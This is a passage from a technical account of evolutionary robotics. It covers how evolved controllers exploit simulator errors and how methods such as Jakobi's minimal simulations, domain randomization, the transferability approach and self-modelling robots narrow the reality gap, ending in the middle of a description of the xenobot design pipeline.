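The measured noise level gave the best match in both tasks. None of the ten controllers evolved at that level scored below 6, compared with four of the ten evolved without noise and two of the ten evolved with double noise. However, the scores are subjective, and Jakobi and colleagues do not mention hiding the noise level from the scorers.

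The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs written for simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. In these experiments, every network behaved at least somewhat similarly in simulation and on the real robot. But the Khepera has very accurate motors, and the team acknowledged that the robot was probably far easier to simulate than many others.

One controller evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees in simulation and circled the room forever. Real turns are never exact, and the controller ignored the sensors on one side, so the real robot eventually hit objects. If each turn is off by a random 3 degrees and nothing corrects the error, the robot's heading is typically 12 degrees out after 16 turns, or four laps. It then drifts about 8 centimetres to the side over the next 40 centimetres.

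### How a controller exploited noise

A light seeker evolved with double noise had the worst match in the experiment, 2 out of 10. It scored 7 for quality in simulation, but on the Khepera it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

The network used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot pointed straight at the lamp, both sensors received little light. The network sorted readings into bands, and when noise was low, the two readings never rose above the lowest band together, so the robot did not move forward. In the simulation, the extra noise sometimes pushed both readings above that band at once, and the robot advanced.

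Doubling the noise in simulation can make pushes forward much more frequent. Suppose that each of the two readings is two standard deviations of the real noise below the next band. With the real noise, both readings cross at once in about 0.05 per cent of updates, or about once in three minutes at ten updates a second. With twice the noise, the next band is only one standard deviation away, and both cross in about 2.5 per cent of updates, or about once in 4 seconds. In a 20-second trial, the simulated robot gets about five pushes forward, and the real one probably gets none.

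This was a physics exploit, although it involved no free energy. The controller scored well because the simulated sensors were noisier than real ones.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

The extra noise was present in every trial, so a controller could depend on it. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed varying the noise level between trials. The light seeker would then have failed in the quiet trials, lowering its average score.

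He extended the idea to everything in a simulation. The designer first chooses a "base set" of features that the behaviour should use, such as how the wheels respond to commands. The program models these features reasonably well and varies them slightly between trials, so that controllers evolve to tolerate errors in the model. Everything else in the simulation, which Jakobi calls the implementation aspects, varies so much between trials that a controller can do well consistently only by ignoring it. The resulting minimal simulation can be crude and fast because only a few of its features need to be accurate.

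In one of Jakobi's examples, a Khepera drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards that side at the junction. Its infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze it senses just the walls of a straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated two endless corridors and no junction. When the robot had travelled far enough along the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of the second and turned it 90 degrees to face a wall.

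This left a solid wall behind the simulated robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. In some trials they were at their maximum, in others they were low, and in others they were random. He also varied these features between trials:

| Feature | Range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Controller should not rely on it |
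| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Controller should not rely on it |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Controller should not rely on it |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5° either side | Controller should not rely on it |
| Error in wheel speed | Up to 1 cm/s either way | Controller should tolerate it |

The wheel errors forced controllers to use the walls to steer. If one wheel ran 1 centimetre per second faster than the other, the simulated robot turned by about 11 degrees every second. At its top speed of 8 centimetres per second, it needed at least five seconds to reach the junction. Without steering, it would have turned by 55 degrees and hit a wall.

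Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 for each correct turn. Suppose that one controller remembers the light only when the wall behind it gives high readings, and otherwise guesses. If the readings are high in a third of the trials, its average bonus is about 67, while a controller that ignores the wall behind it can earn 100. If the readings had been high in every trial, both would have earned 100, and selection would not have favoured either one.

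The simulation took about 300 lines of code. A run lasted around four hours, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months. Jakobi loaded a typical evolved network onto a Khepera and tested it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The robot turned the correct way every time, even though the narrowest corridor was outside the range of widths used during evolution.

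### A robot with a warped mirror

Jakobi's second example dealt with the faults of one machine, the Sussex gantry robot, a camera that hangs from a frame and moves as if it were on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while overhead lamps flashed on and off. Its mirror was slightly warped and set at the wrong angle, its drive chains were loose, and it sometimes jammed.

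Jakobi tilted the simulated view by a different amount in each trial, between 1 and 8 degrees, and varied how sluggishly the robot responded, rather than modelling these faults precisely. He also left out the flashing lamps. The program only ensured that black walls looked darker than white shapes, and changed how the brightness varied within those limits.

The real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. Earlier controllers, which had evolved on the gantry itself, were about 80 per cent reliable and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi also used a different type of network, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new simulation.

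He had started with the earlier type of network, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. This is one drawback of the method, because a task with enough variation to guarantee transfer may be too hard for evolution to solve. The implementation aspects are also difficult to find, since many are accidental by-products of the program.

Jakobi's variation, like Fontijne's random changes to gravity and friction, does not remove errors that are present in every version of the simulation.

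### The Golem robots

People had designed the bodies of the Khepera and the gantry robot. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved the bodies too and had a machine build them. Their robots consist of bars connected by ball joints. A neural network lengthens and shortens some of the bars, which pushes the robot along. The robots have no sensors, so they cannot react if a limb slips.

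Each run began with 200 robots that had no bars or neurons. Mutations added, removed, resized or split bars and connected neurons to them. A robot's score was the net distance its centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its neural network. Usually nothing moved for the first several tens of generations, and runs lasted 300 to 600 generations.

A program converted selected winners into solid shapes with room for motors. A 3D printer then built each body in one piece, including the joints, which took between 12 and 22 hours. After that, a person only had to snap in the motors. Lipson and Pollack published results for three robots:

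| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality (cm) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

The real distances include a correction because the printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones. Without it, they are 35, 18 and 15 centimetres.

All three robots moved by the same mechanisms as in simulation. The arrow, for example, used its two side limbs in perfect alternation with a central one. Lipson and Pollack attribute the shortfall in distance to slipping limbs and conclude that the simulated friction was unrealistic.

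The change in the ranking affects evolution more than the lost distance does, because selection depends on which robots score highest. The tetrahedron was the slowest of the three in simulation and the fastest in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe measuring this by the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is close to 1 when the simulation predicts real performance well. For the three Golem robots, the correlation is about −0.8.

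Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is what one would expect if selection had favoured bodies that benefited from too much grip in the simulator. In that case, the simulator had modelled slipping badly and the robots had exploited the error.

### Motion without momentum

Most simulators used for virtual creatures calculate speeds, and many of the exploits described so far depend on getting those speeds wrong. The Golem simulator avoided the problem by using quasi-static motion, which treats movement as a series of poses that are each balanced and at rest. After changing the length of each moving bar by at most 1 centimetre, the program shifted the joints until it had minimised

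E = E₁ + E₂ + E₃,

where E₁ is the elastic energy in the bars, E₂ is the energy due to the body's height, and E₃ is a penalty for overlaps between parts or with the ground. The next step began from that pose.

The exploits used by Sims's self-striking jumpers and Cheney's vibrating robots could not have worked in this simulator. If a limb overlaps the ground, the program moves it out but leaves it with no speed, so it cannot launch the body. Twitching fast adds no energy either, because the program stores no speeds that an integration error could increase.

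Measurement loopholes remain possible. If a tall robot loses its balance, the program finds a lower, stable pose for it, which shifts its centre of mass sideways. Lipson and Pollack do not report a robot that won by falling over.

The restriction also rules out legitimate movements. Lipson and Pollack write that their simulator can handle crawling and walking but not jumping. A body in mid-air is not balanced, so the program would put it back on the ground. Running is also impossible, because a runner leaves the ground between steps.

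Whether a robot is slow enough for this method depends on how quickly its parts accelerate. If a limb swings 1 centimetre to each side once every two seconds, its peak acceleration is about 1 per cent of gravity, so ignoring momentum makes little difference. If it swings the same distance five times a second, the peak is about equal to gravity. The limb's motion could then lift it off the floor, and the simulator would be wrong about almost everything the robot did.

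Engineers still use this approach. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend that robots move slowly at first when a controller is transferred from simulation to hardware, and they cite experiments in which quasi-static motion made object handling easier to transfer to a real robot.

### Domain randomization

Jakobi's method requires the designer to build a special simulation for each task and decide what the behaviour should rely on. Robot learning now mostly uses a simpler version called domain randomization. The designer takes a standard simulator and trains the controller in many copies of it with different settings, hoping that the real robot falls within the range. Aljalbout and colleagues count a 2017 drone navigation project among the earliest applications, but Jakobi had published the underlying idea 20 years earlier.

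*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which changes properties such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which changes properties such as mass and friction. Jakobi's earlier gantry experiment used both.

*MorFiC* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, uses a typical set-up. The program picks a random friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, delays the motor commands by up to six time steps and shoves the robot every 15 seconds. With 4,096 simulations running in parallel, training takes 400 million time steps, or about two hours on a laptop's graphics processor. At 5 milliseconds per step, that is 23 days of simulated time, or about 280 times faster than real time. Jakobi's maze simulation ran about 3,000 times faster than real time on a 1990s workstation, but it didn't have to simulate legs or collisions.

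Domain randomization works well enough to have become routine. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to robot hands that handle objects skilfully, four-legged robots that walk and drones that race at champion level. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, calls it highly effective for legged robots and describes a two-legged robot that withstood real disturbances after training with random pushes.

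*Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites theoretical support for the method in a 2021 proof of an upper bound on the gap under uniform randomization and a 2025 proof about how much data the method needs. The 2025 result applies only to linear systems, so it does not cover walking robots, whose feet repeatedly touch and leave the floor.

A recent failure resembles the case of the Khepera that turned by exactly 90 degrees. The humanoid robots in *HuMBLE* (2026) learned to walk by imitating people. Their stiff ankles caused no problems in simulation, but on real ground the robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team fixed this by adding random bumps to the simulated floor. They waited until halfway through training to do so, because earlier variation could have spoiled the style of the movement. They also randomized different properties for different robots, such as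 joint friction for one whose ankles tended to stick.

### Limits and costs of randomization

The settings that a simulator offers also limit what domain randomization can cover. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's settings has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque at each joint:

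applied torque = commanded torque + p(s),

where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and the settings determine the function p. The method covers the real robot only if some combination of settings produces the right p. If the simulator has no model of how gears stick and slip, no combination will.

Cha and colleagues therefore generate p with a small neural network and give it new random weights at the start of each trial. The added torque can then depend on the robot's state in ways that the simulator's equations do not allow. They report that controllers trained this way were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomization, both in simulation and on a 1.8-metre-tall humanoid robot. As in Jakobi's method, the rule for the disturbance stays fixed during a trial and changes between trials, so a controller cannot learn to depend on any one rule.

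The same limit applies to physics exploits. Randomizing the can's mass, for example, would not have stopped PhysX from throwing the can out of the basket.

Even when the range includes the real robot, the controller may become too cautious. A robot that must not slip and cannot tell one floor from another has to limit its acceleration to what the slipperiest floor allows. With friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, as in *MorFiC*, that limit is about 4.9 metres per second squared. The floor with the most grip would allow 12.3, so the robot uses only 40 per cent of the available grip there. Extending the range down to 0.2 lowers the limit to about 2 on every floor. A controller can avoid some of this loss if it learns to estimate friction from its own recent movements.

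The review of two-legged robots lists this caution as a drawback, along with needing much more training data. Ranges that are too narrow may leave out the real robot, but widening them too far can make the task impossible to learn, as Jakobi found with his first networks for the gantry. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes automatic domain randomization, which avoids setting the ranges by hand and makes the simulated world more varied as the controller improves.

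According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), controllers trained with fixed ranges tend to do worse on the real robot than those whose training adapts. The most advanced adaptive methods adjust the simulation using data from the real robot. Other approaches test some candidates on the robot during evolution or learn corrections to the simulator.

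*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises designers of fast or precise robots to measure the important properties first and randomize only what remains uncertain. The 1995 experiment is consistent with this advice, since controllers evolved with noise at the measured level transferred better than those evolved with double that noise. The text also recommends testing the finished controller with settings and delays absent from training, and warns that its behaviour is not guaranteed far outside the training range.

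## The transferability experiments: testing a few candidates on the robot

Added noise and domain randomization prepare a controller for the robot, but the controller runs on it only at the end. The transferability approach uses the robot during evolution. The experimenter runs a few candidates on it, measures how far each one's behaviour departs from its simulation, and uses the results to predict which other candidates are simulated inaccurately. Evolution then favours controllers that score well and are probably simulated accurately.

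Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the method in Paris. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret et al., 2013) introduces it with an unusual experiment, in which they charted the reality gap for every gait a simple robot could perform.

### A map of the reality gap

The robot had four legs and eight motors. Each joint swung back and forth once a second, and two numbers between 0 and 1, p₁ and p₂, determined the whole gait:

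joint angle = 75° × (±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ)).

Here p₁ sets the angle the joint swings around, and p₂ sets the width of the swing. The sign differs between the two diagonal pairs of legs, and φ puts the lower joint of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds.

Mouret and colleagues first evolved the two numbers only in simulation, using the Bullet engine. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The standard deviation was 55 millimetres in simulation but 425 on the robot, so controllers with almost the same simulated score performed very differently in reality. The team blames slipping feet, which the contact model handled poorly, and unstable gaits, in which small errors grow.

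They then ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation, and filled in the rest of each map by interpolation. The physical trials lasted 10 seconds each, or more than 15 hours in total. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one is noisier and seems to have only one that matters. In one corner, gaits score highly in simulation but very badly in reality, so a search that climbs the peak there will produce a controller that is useless on the real robot.

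But the maps also overlap. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and looked much the same in simulation and on the robot. Mouret and colleagues concluded that the simulator was accurate for some gaits, and that they needed a way to keep evolution among those gaits.

### Evolving for distance and predicted transfer

Nobody can run 5,500 physical trials for every new robot, so the method estimates the mismatch from a handful:

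1. Run a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot, and measure the mismatch between the two.
2. Fit a model that predicts the mismatch of an untested controller from its simulated behaviour.
3. Evolve controllers in simulation for two objectives, a long distance and a small predicted mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, run on the robot the controller that differs most from the rest of the population, and add the result to the model's data.
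5. At the end, pick the controller that travels furthest among those whose predicted mismatch is below a chosen limit.

With 40 controllers and 200 generations, a run needs about 8,000 simulated tests but only about 10 physical ones.

The mismatch is the sum of squared distances between the robot's simulated and real positions along its path. This measure can detect the difference when a robot covers a metre by leaping in simulation but by crawling in reality, which a simpler comparison of final distances would miss.

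To predict the mismatch, the model uses the distance the simulated robot covered, its average height and its final heading. It averages the mismatches of the controllers already tested and gives more weight to those with similar behaviour. One common choice is to weight each by 1/d², where d is its distance from the new controller in these three measurements. Suppose that one tested gait had a mismatch of 10 and another had 90, and that the new gait is three times as far from the second as from the first. The prediction is then

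(10 × 1 + 90 × 1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 18.

Evolution treats distance and predicted mismatch as separate objectives, as in Corucci's soft-robot runs. Suppose gait A covers 1,400 millimetres with a predicted mismatch of 90, gait B covers 1,150 with 10, and gait C covers 1,100 with 30. The search drops C because B goes farther with less mismatch, but it keeps both A and B because neither is better on both objectives. If the experimenter sets a mismatch limit of 20, they choose B, although A has the higher simulated score.

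### Results on the quadruped

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), by Cully and Mouret, reports that the gait evolved by testing a few candidates on the robot covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot. The gait evolved in simulation alone went 10 centimetres farther in simulation (1.29 metres) but 68 centimetres less on the robot (0.41 metres).

Mouret and colleagues also compared the method with other ways of using a small number of physical trials, making at least ten runs of each. In one, they evolved controllers directly on the robot, with 20 trials. In another, they evolved controllers in simulation and then improved the winner on the robot in 10 small steps. The steps helped, but the final gaits were much worse than those of the transferability approach, perhaps because the steps were too small to leave the bad corner of the map. The team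 tried models that predicted the real distance directly, but these did no better than evolution on the robot.

Their explanation is that the distance is harder to predict than the mismatch. A model that predicts how far any gait will carry a robot has to reproduce much of the mechanics of walking, which takes more than a few trials. A simple rule can often identify gaits that will fail to transfer, such as those that oscillate very fast or lift the body implausibly high.

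Many physics exploits have such telltale signs. If the model received the frequency of a movement, one physical test of a twitching creature would count against every fast twitcher in the population. The model received only distance, height and heading, so it could identify twitchers only if they also travelled unusually far or ended up facing an unusual direction.

The method does not protect against measurement loopholes. Sims's toppling towers would have a small predicted mismatch between simulation and reality, so evolution would favour them even more.

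The transferability approach also misses good gaits that the simulator gets wrong. The best gaits on the real map covered about 1,500 millimetres, and the approach found one that covered 1,090, less than three-quarters of that distance. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, a 2020 review, makes the same point about design in general, that the accuracy of the model still limits it.

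Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that the quadruped was an easy test, with only two numbers to evolve and many good solutions. They report similar results with an e-puck, another small wheeled robot, in a maze task based on Jakobi's. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

Evolving bodies this way would be slower, because each physical test needs a new robot. Printing ten bodies like those of the Golem robots would take five to nine days.

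### A robot that modelled its own body

Physical trials can also correct the simulator. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out how its own parts were arranged. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured its body's tilt. Its program started with the number of parts but no information about how they fitted together.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then evolved 15 self-models, which were simulated robots with different bodies that would have tilted in a similar way. It next searched for a movement for which the self-models' predicted tilts differed most. Suppose that half of the models have a long left leg and half a short one. If every model predicts the same tilt when that leg is lifted, lifting it does little to help the program choose between them. Pushing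 down with it might tilt the long-legged models by 10 degrees and the others not at all, so the robot's real tilt would rule out one group. After 16 movements, the program evolved a gait on the best self-model and the robot performed it.

Bongard and colleagues compared this with two versions that chose movements at random. One performed all 16 before it built any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. They ran each version 30 times, with about the same amount of computing:

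| | Random, all at once | Random, alternating | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Average error of the best model (cm) | 9.62 | 9.70 | 7.31 |
| Average error in leg length after damage (cm) | 5.60 | 4.55 | 2.17 |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 8 and 13 correct body plans could be chance, but the drop in model error is much too large to be. Even the best version got the body plan wrong in more than half of its runs.

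The last row comes from a second set of runs, after the lower part of one leg had broken off. The robot started from a correct model of its intact body and only had to work out which parts had changed length. It then evolved a new gait on the revised model and kept moving forward.

Bongard and colleagues picked the run whose self-models agreed best and evolved 30 gaits on its best model, without further physical trials. On the robot, these gaits showed a clear forward trend, while 30 random ones did not. The distances still differed from the predictions, which the team attributes mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. The figure of 16 movements also somewhat understates the physical testing, because the team chose that model from 30 runs, which used 480 movements in all.

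The program could change only the simulated body, so the method assumes that the error is there. If the robot's feet slip more than they do in the simulator, rearranging the simulated limbs won't correct that error, and the program may choose a wrong body that happens to compensate for it.

### Tuning the simulator of a robot dog

Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, at the University of Chile, assumed that the errors were in the simulator's settings. They belonged to a team that entered Sony's AIBO robot dogs in a robot football league. *UCHILSIM* (Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2005) describes a simulator built on the Open Dynamics Engine and a procedure called Back to Reality.

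The procedure alternates between simulation and the robot. A genetic algorithm first evolves gaits in simulation, scoring each by its speed over 20 seconds. The team then times some of the best on a real AIBO. A second genetic algorithm adjusts the simulator's settings, including the friction between the legs and the carpet, until the simulated speeds come close to the real ones. Meanwhile, the robot improves the best gait by trying small changes. The next round of evolution uses the adjusted simulator.

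Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar say that this considerably improved their team's walking. In a later paper, *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics* (2007), they report that it also produced a kick that worked on the real robot. The simulator needs only the difference between the simulated and real scores as feedback, which is much easier to collect than a full recording of the robot's movement.

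However, a score carries little information about why the simulation and the robot differ. Suppose a simulated AIBO takes two 10-centimetre strides a second and moves at 20 centimetres per second, while the real one manages 15. The real robot's feet might slip and lose a quarter of each stride, or its motors might be unable to complete a stride longer than 7.5 centimetres. Adding either effect to the simulator makes the speeds match. But if evolution then produces a gait with four 5-centimetre strides a second, the simulator predicts 15 centimetres per second with slipping feet and 20 with weak motors. Using several different gaits, as Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar did, reduces the risk of choosing the wrong explanation.

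Changing a simulator's settings cannot add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Mouret and colleagues use this as an argument against correcting simulators in general, since an algorithm is unlikely to discover fluid dynamics inside a simulator of rigid bodies. The transferability approach only has to learn that movements which depend on the fluid fail to transfer. It assumes that the simulator is accurate for at least some good behaviour. If it isn't, the robot trials will show only that every candidate fails.

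### The hexapod that walked on its elbows

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot for damage by evolving thousands of gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts gaits into a grid and keeps the fastest in each cell. The grid had six dimensions, one for each foot's share of time on the ground. If the program divides each share into five bands, the grid has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The algorithm mutates a stored gait, simulates the result, finds its cell, and replaces the gait already there if the new one is faster.

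One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. According to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, the team thought such a gait was impossible, but the algorithm found one. A video showed that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Nothing in the account suggests a fault in the physics. Foot contact was supposed to measure how much the robot used each leg, but this gait used the legs constantly while recording no contact. This is a measurement loophole, though a harmless one, because the team wanted as many different gaits as possible. It could mislead a robot looking for a way to spare a broken leg, since the grid would list all six legs as unused.

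After damage, the physical robot searches the stored gaits using Bayesian optimization, which starts from the simulated speeds and revises these estimates after each trial. Suppose the fastest stored gait relies on the left front leg, which has just broken. The robot tries the gait and barely moves, so the program lowers its estimate for that gait and for others with similar patterns of foot contact. The next gait it tries will probably put less weight on the broken leg.

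*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that the robot found a good gait for every kind of damage tested, after about a dozen trials. The simulations had used an intact robot, so each gait had to cope with the damage as well as the usual simulation errors. Unlike Bongard's robot, the hexapod did not diagnose the damage, because it only needed one of its thousands of gaits to work.

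Cully and Mouret also combined stored gaits with the transferability approach so that a six-legged robot could walk in any direction. Evolution collected gaits that took the robot to different places around its starting point, and a few short physical trials helped exclude those that would not transfer.

### Evolution on physical robots alone

If every test takes place on a real robot, there is no simulator to exploit. In *Evolutionary developmental robotics*, Vujovic, Rosendo and colleagues evolved small walking robots, using a robotic arm to build and test each one. The arm made the legs from hot glue and attached them to a 6-centimetre cube containing a motor and a battery. A camera measured how far the robot travelled in 10 seconds, and the arm then pushed it off the table into a padded box.

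The genotype set each leg's length, the legs' thickness and angle, and how far the motor swung them. One experiment began with ten random designs and added ten in each later generation, for about 50 designs over five generations. The published ranges allow some 7,500 combinations, so the arm built fewer than 1 per cent of them. Sims's system tested thousands of creatures an hour, while the arm had to build each robot and could work for up to five hours before someone had to restock it.

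In two other experiments, the legs grew during a robot's life. The arm replaced the legs twice with larger ones and tested the robot at each size. These experiments had only five robots per generation because each robot needed three tests.

Vujovic and colleagues considered adding simulation to save time but decided it would be useless because the soft glue deformed so much against the floor. The transferability approach has the least to offer for this kind of robot.

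The team also found that similar robots could receive different scores in real trials, so luck affects which designs are selected. Suppose ten designs are equally good, each travelling 20 centimetres on average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres between trials. If each gets one trial, the best score will typically be nearly 28 centimetres. Selection then favours that design as a clear improvement, but the next generation inherits nothing useful. Averaging four trials per design would halve the standard deviation of the scores but require four times as many trials.

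Wear can also weaken a motor during a run, which makes later designs look worse than earlier ones, and a violent gait can break the robot. Designs can still exploit measurement loopholes, such as by falling in the right direction.

### Predicting the simulator's errors

By 2017, Mouret's group had built its own simulators on three physics engines, the Open Dynamics Engine, Bullet and DART. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis write that none made a notable difference to accuracy and all produced reality gaps. They add that exploding robots like Taylor and Massey's are common in evolutionary experiments, because breaking the joints lets the main body travel at high speed.

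Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubted that any simulator would ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. A laptop can now run thousands of simulated robots at once, so speed is less of an obstacle, but accuracy is still a problem, at least for impacts, as Wang and colleagues found with their bouncing ball.

They proposed that a simulator should report its confidence along with each score. One way to estimate confidence is to repeat the simulation with different settings. This example uses invented distances, in metres:

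| Friction coefficient | Gait A | Gait B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

A simulator that always uses 0.8 ranks gait A first. The repeated runs show that A depends on one particular value, so a cautious experimenter would test B on the robot. Domain randomization uses the same kind of variation but usually averages the scores, whereas Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would also use the spread between them. Neither method can reveal an error that occurs at every setting. They also propose a shared database of simulated behaviours and their results on real robots, which could reveal such errors but would need many people using the same simulator.

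The adaptive forms of domain randomization use robot data to correct the simulator, as Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar did. A correction can also go beyond the simulator's own settings. Cha and colleagues used random networks to generate the extra torque at each joint, but with recordings from the robot, a team could estimate that torque instead. For a joint with a moment of inertia I,

missing torque = I × (real acceleration − simulated acceleration).

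If I is 0.1 kilogram square metres and the joint accelerates at 15 radians per second squared but the simulator predicts 20, the missing torque is −0.5 newton metres. A network fitted to many such measurements can add the missing torque to the simulation, even if nobody knows whether it comes from friction, slack gears or a slow motor.

The fit is reliable only for movements like those in the recordings. If the team recorded the robot walking slowly, the network's torque for a fast gait is a guess. Some guesses will push the simulated robot forward, and a search over thousands of gaits will tend to keep the gaits that benefit. The correction can therefore create new physics exploits, so the team would have to run some of the new gaits on the robot and refit the network as evolution proceeds.

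## Soft robots and xenobots: evolved designs built from silicone and living cells

Vujovic's team saw no use in simulating its soft-legged robots. A builder can test that view directly with voxel robots like Cheney's by casting each cube in silicone and gluing the cubes together in the simulated arrangement. Some of the same researchers later built evolved voxel designs from living frog cells.

### Silicone voxel robots

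Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, considered every robot that fits in a 2 × 2 × 2 grid of cubes. Each of the eight positions can be empty or hold either a passive cube or an active one that inflates, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, designs. The team could simulate them all in under two hours, so it did not need evolution. Each simulated robot settled for a quarter of a second, so that falling would not count, and then inflated its active cubes together 15 times. Its score was the distance its centre of mass moved in any direction.

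The real cubes were hollow and 1.5 centimetres long, with walls 1 millimetre thick. An earlier robot with cubes twice as long could not support its own weight and only pulsed in place.

The team built 108 designs but tested only nine for movement, three times each, on a surface dusted with cornstarch to reduce friction. The other 99 show that the shapes can be built, but not whether they move as predicted.

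Of the nine designs, the two with the highest simulated scores also travelled furthest in reality. If simulated scores were unrelated to real distance, this would happen by chance once in 36 times. Both had a single cube sticking out like a limb from a flat plate of four, while the other seven filled the whole grid. The result therefore mainly shows that the simulator can correctly rank a body with a limb above a solid block.

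Both winners also moved opposite to the predicted direction. In simulation, one of them pushed itself along with its inflating limb, but the real robot used the limb to pull. The score did not reflect this because it ignored direction. A robot that moves 5 centimetres forward in simulation and 5 centimetres backward in reality gets the same score both times, although it ends up 10 centimetres from its predicted position. Mouret's measure of mismatch, which compares positions along the path, would have shown the error.

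Kriegman and colleagues suspect the friction model. Their simulator assumed that a contact's grip depends only on the force pressing it down. For soft materials, the area of contact also matters. A simple formula that includes both is

grip = μN + τA,

where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force pressing down, A the contact area and τ the strength of the bond between the surfaces. A crawling robot anchors itself with the part that grips better and slides the other part.

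Suppose a bulging cube touches the floor almost at a point and carries 0.04 newtons, while a flat part carries 0.02 newtons over 4 square centimetres. If μ is 0.5 and τ is zero, the bulging cube grips with 0.02 newtons and the flat part with 0.01, so the bulging cube is the anchor. If τ is 50 pascals, the flat part grips with 0.03 newtons and becomes the anchor, which can reverse the robot's direction.

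The team tried many pairs of friction coefficients, but none gave the right direction for all nine robots. Dividing each simulated cube into 27 smaller ones did not help either. Randomizing the coefficients would probably have failed too, because no coefficient value accounts for contact area.

### The xenobot pipeline

Sam Kriegman recalls in Nautilus' *The uncanny valley of xenobots* that he and Josh Bongard could quickly search billions of designs but struggled to build them from synthetic materials. Two biologists, Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin, built them from cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis* instead. These xenobots are less than a millimetre long and consist of skin and heart muscle. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team chose which designs to build.

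The simulated bodies fitted in a grid of 8 by 8 by 7 voxels, each empty, passive or contractile. The genotype was a CPPN, as in Cheney's robots. According to Kriegman's doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020), each run had a population of 50 and lasted 1,000 generations. The team made 100 runs, or about 5 million simulated tests, and took the best design from each run. The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds, after one second of settling.

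The first set of runs produced fast designs that did not transfer. They bounded over dry land with precisely timed contractions and spent almost half of each stride off the ground. Real xenobots sink in water and always keep part of their underside on the dish. The team changed the simulation to match and evolved a second set:

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dry land | Water, with drag on each exposed face |
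| Gravity (m/s²) | 9.81 | 0.1 |
| Contractions per second | 5 | 2 |
| Timing of contractions | Evolved | Random |
| Average time touching the ground | 52.7% | 93.3% |

The low gravity simulates buoyancy. The team made all these changes together, so the results do not show which mattered most. A gait that spends more time on the ground is more realistic, but it may still fail in a real dish.

The second pass also used softer and larger simulated cubes. These vibrate more slowly, which allowed a longer time step. Halving the stiffness and making the cubes five times as long lowers their natural frequency by a factor of about 7. If the time step grows by no more than that factor, late collisions, which powered Cheney's vibrating robots, can add no more energy than before.

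### Filters for robustness and construction

The team then tested how well each of the 100 winners tolerated changes in muscle timing. They made 20 copies of each design and shifted the timing of every contractile voxel by a random amount, typically about a tenth of a second, or a fifth of a cycle. They ranked the designs by average distance and considered the highest-ranked first.

A design also had to meet three building requirements:

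- The layers at two opposite faces of the body each had to consist of a single tissue, because the builders stacked the tissue in layers.
- Any gap had to be at least two voxels wide, because living cells close narrow gaps.
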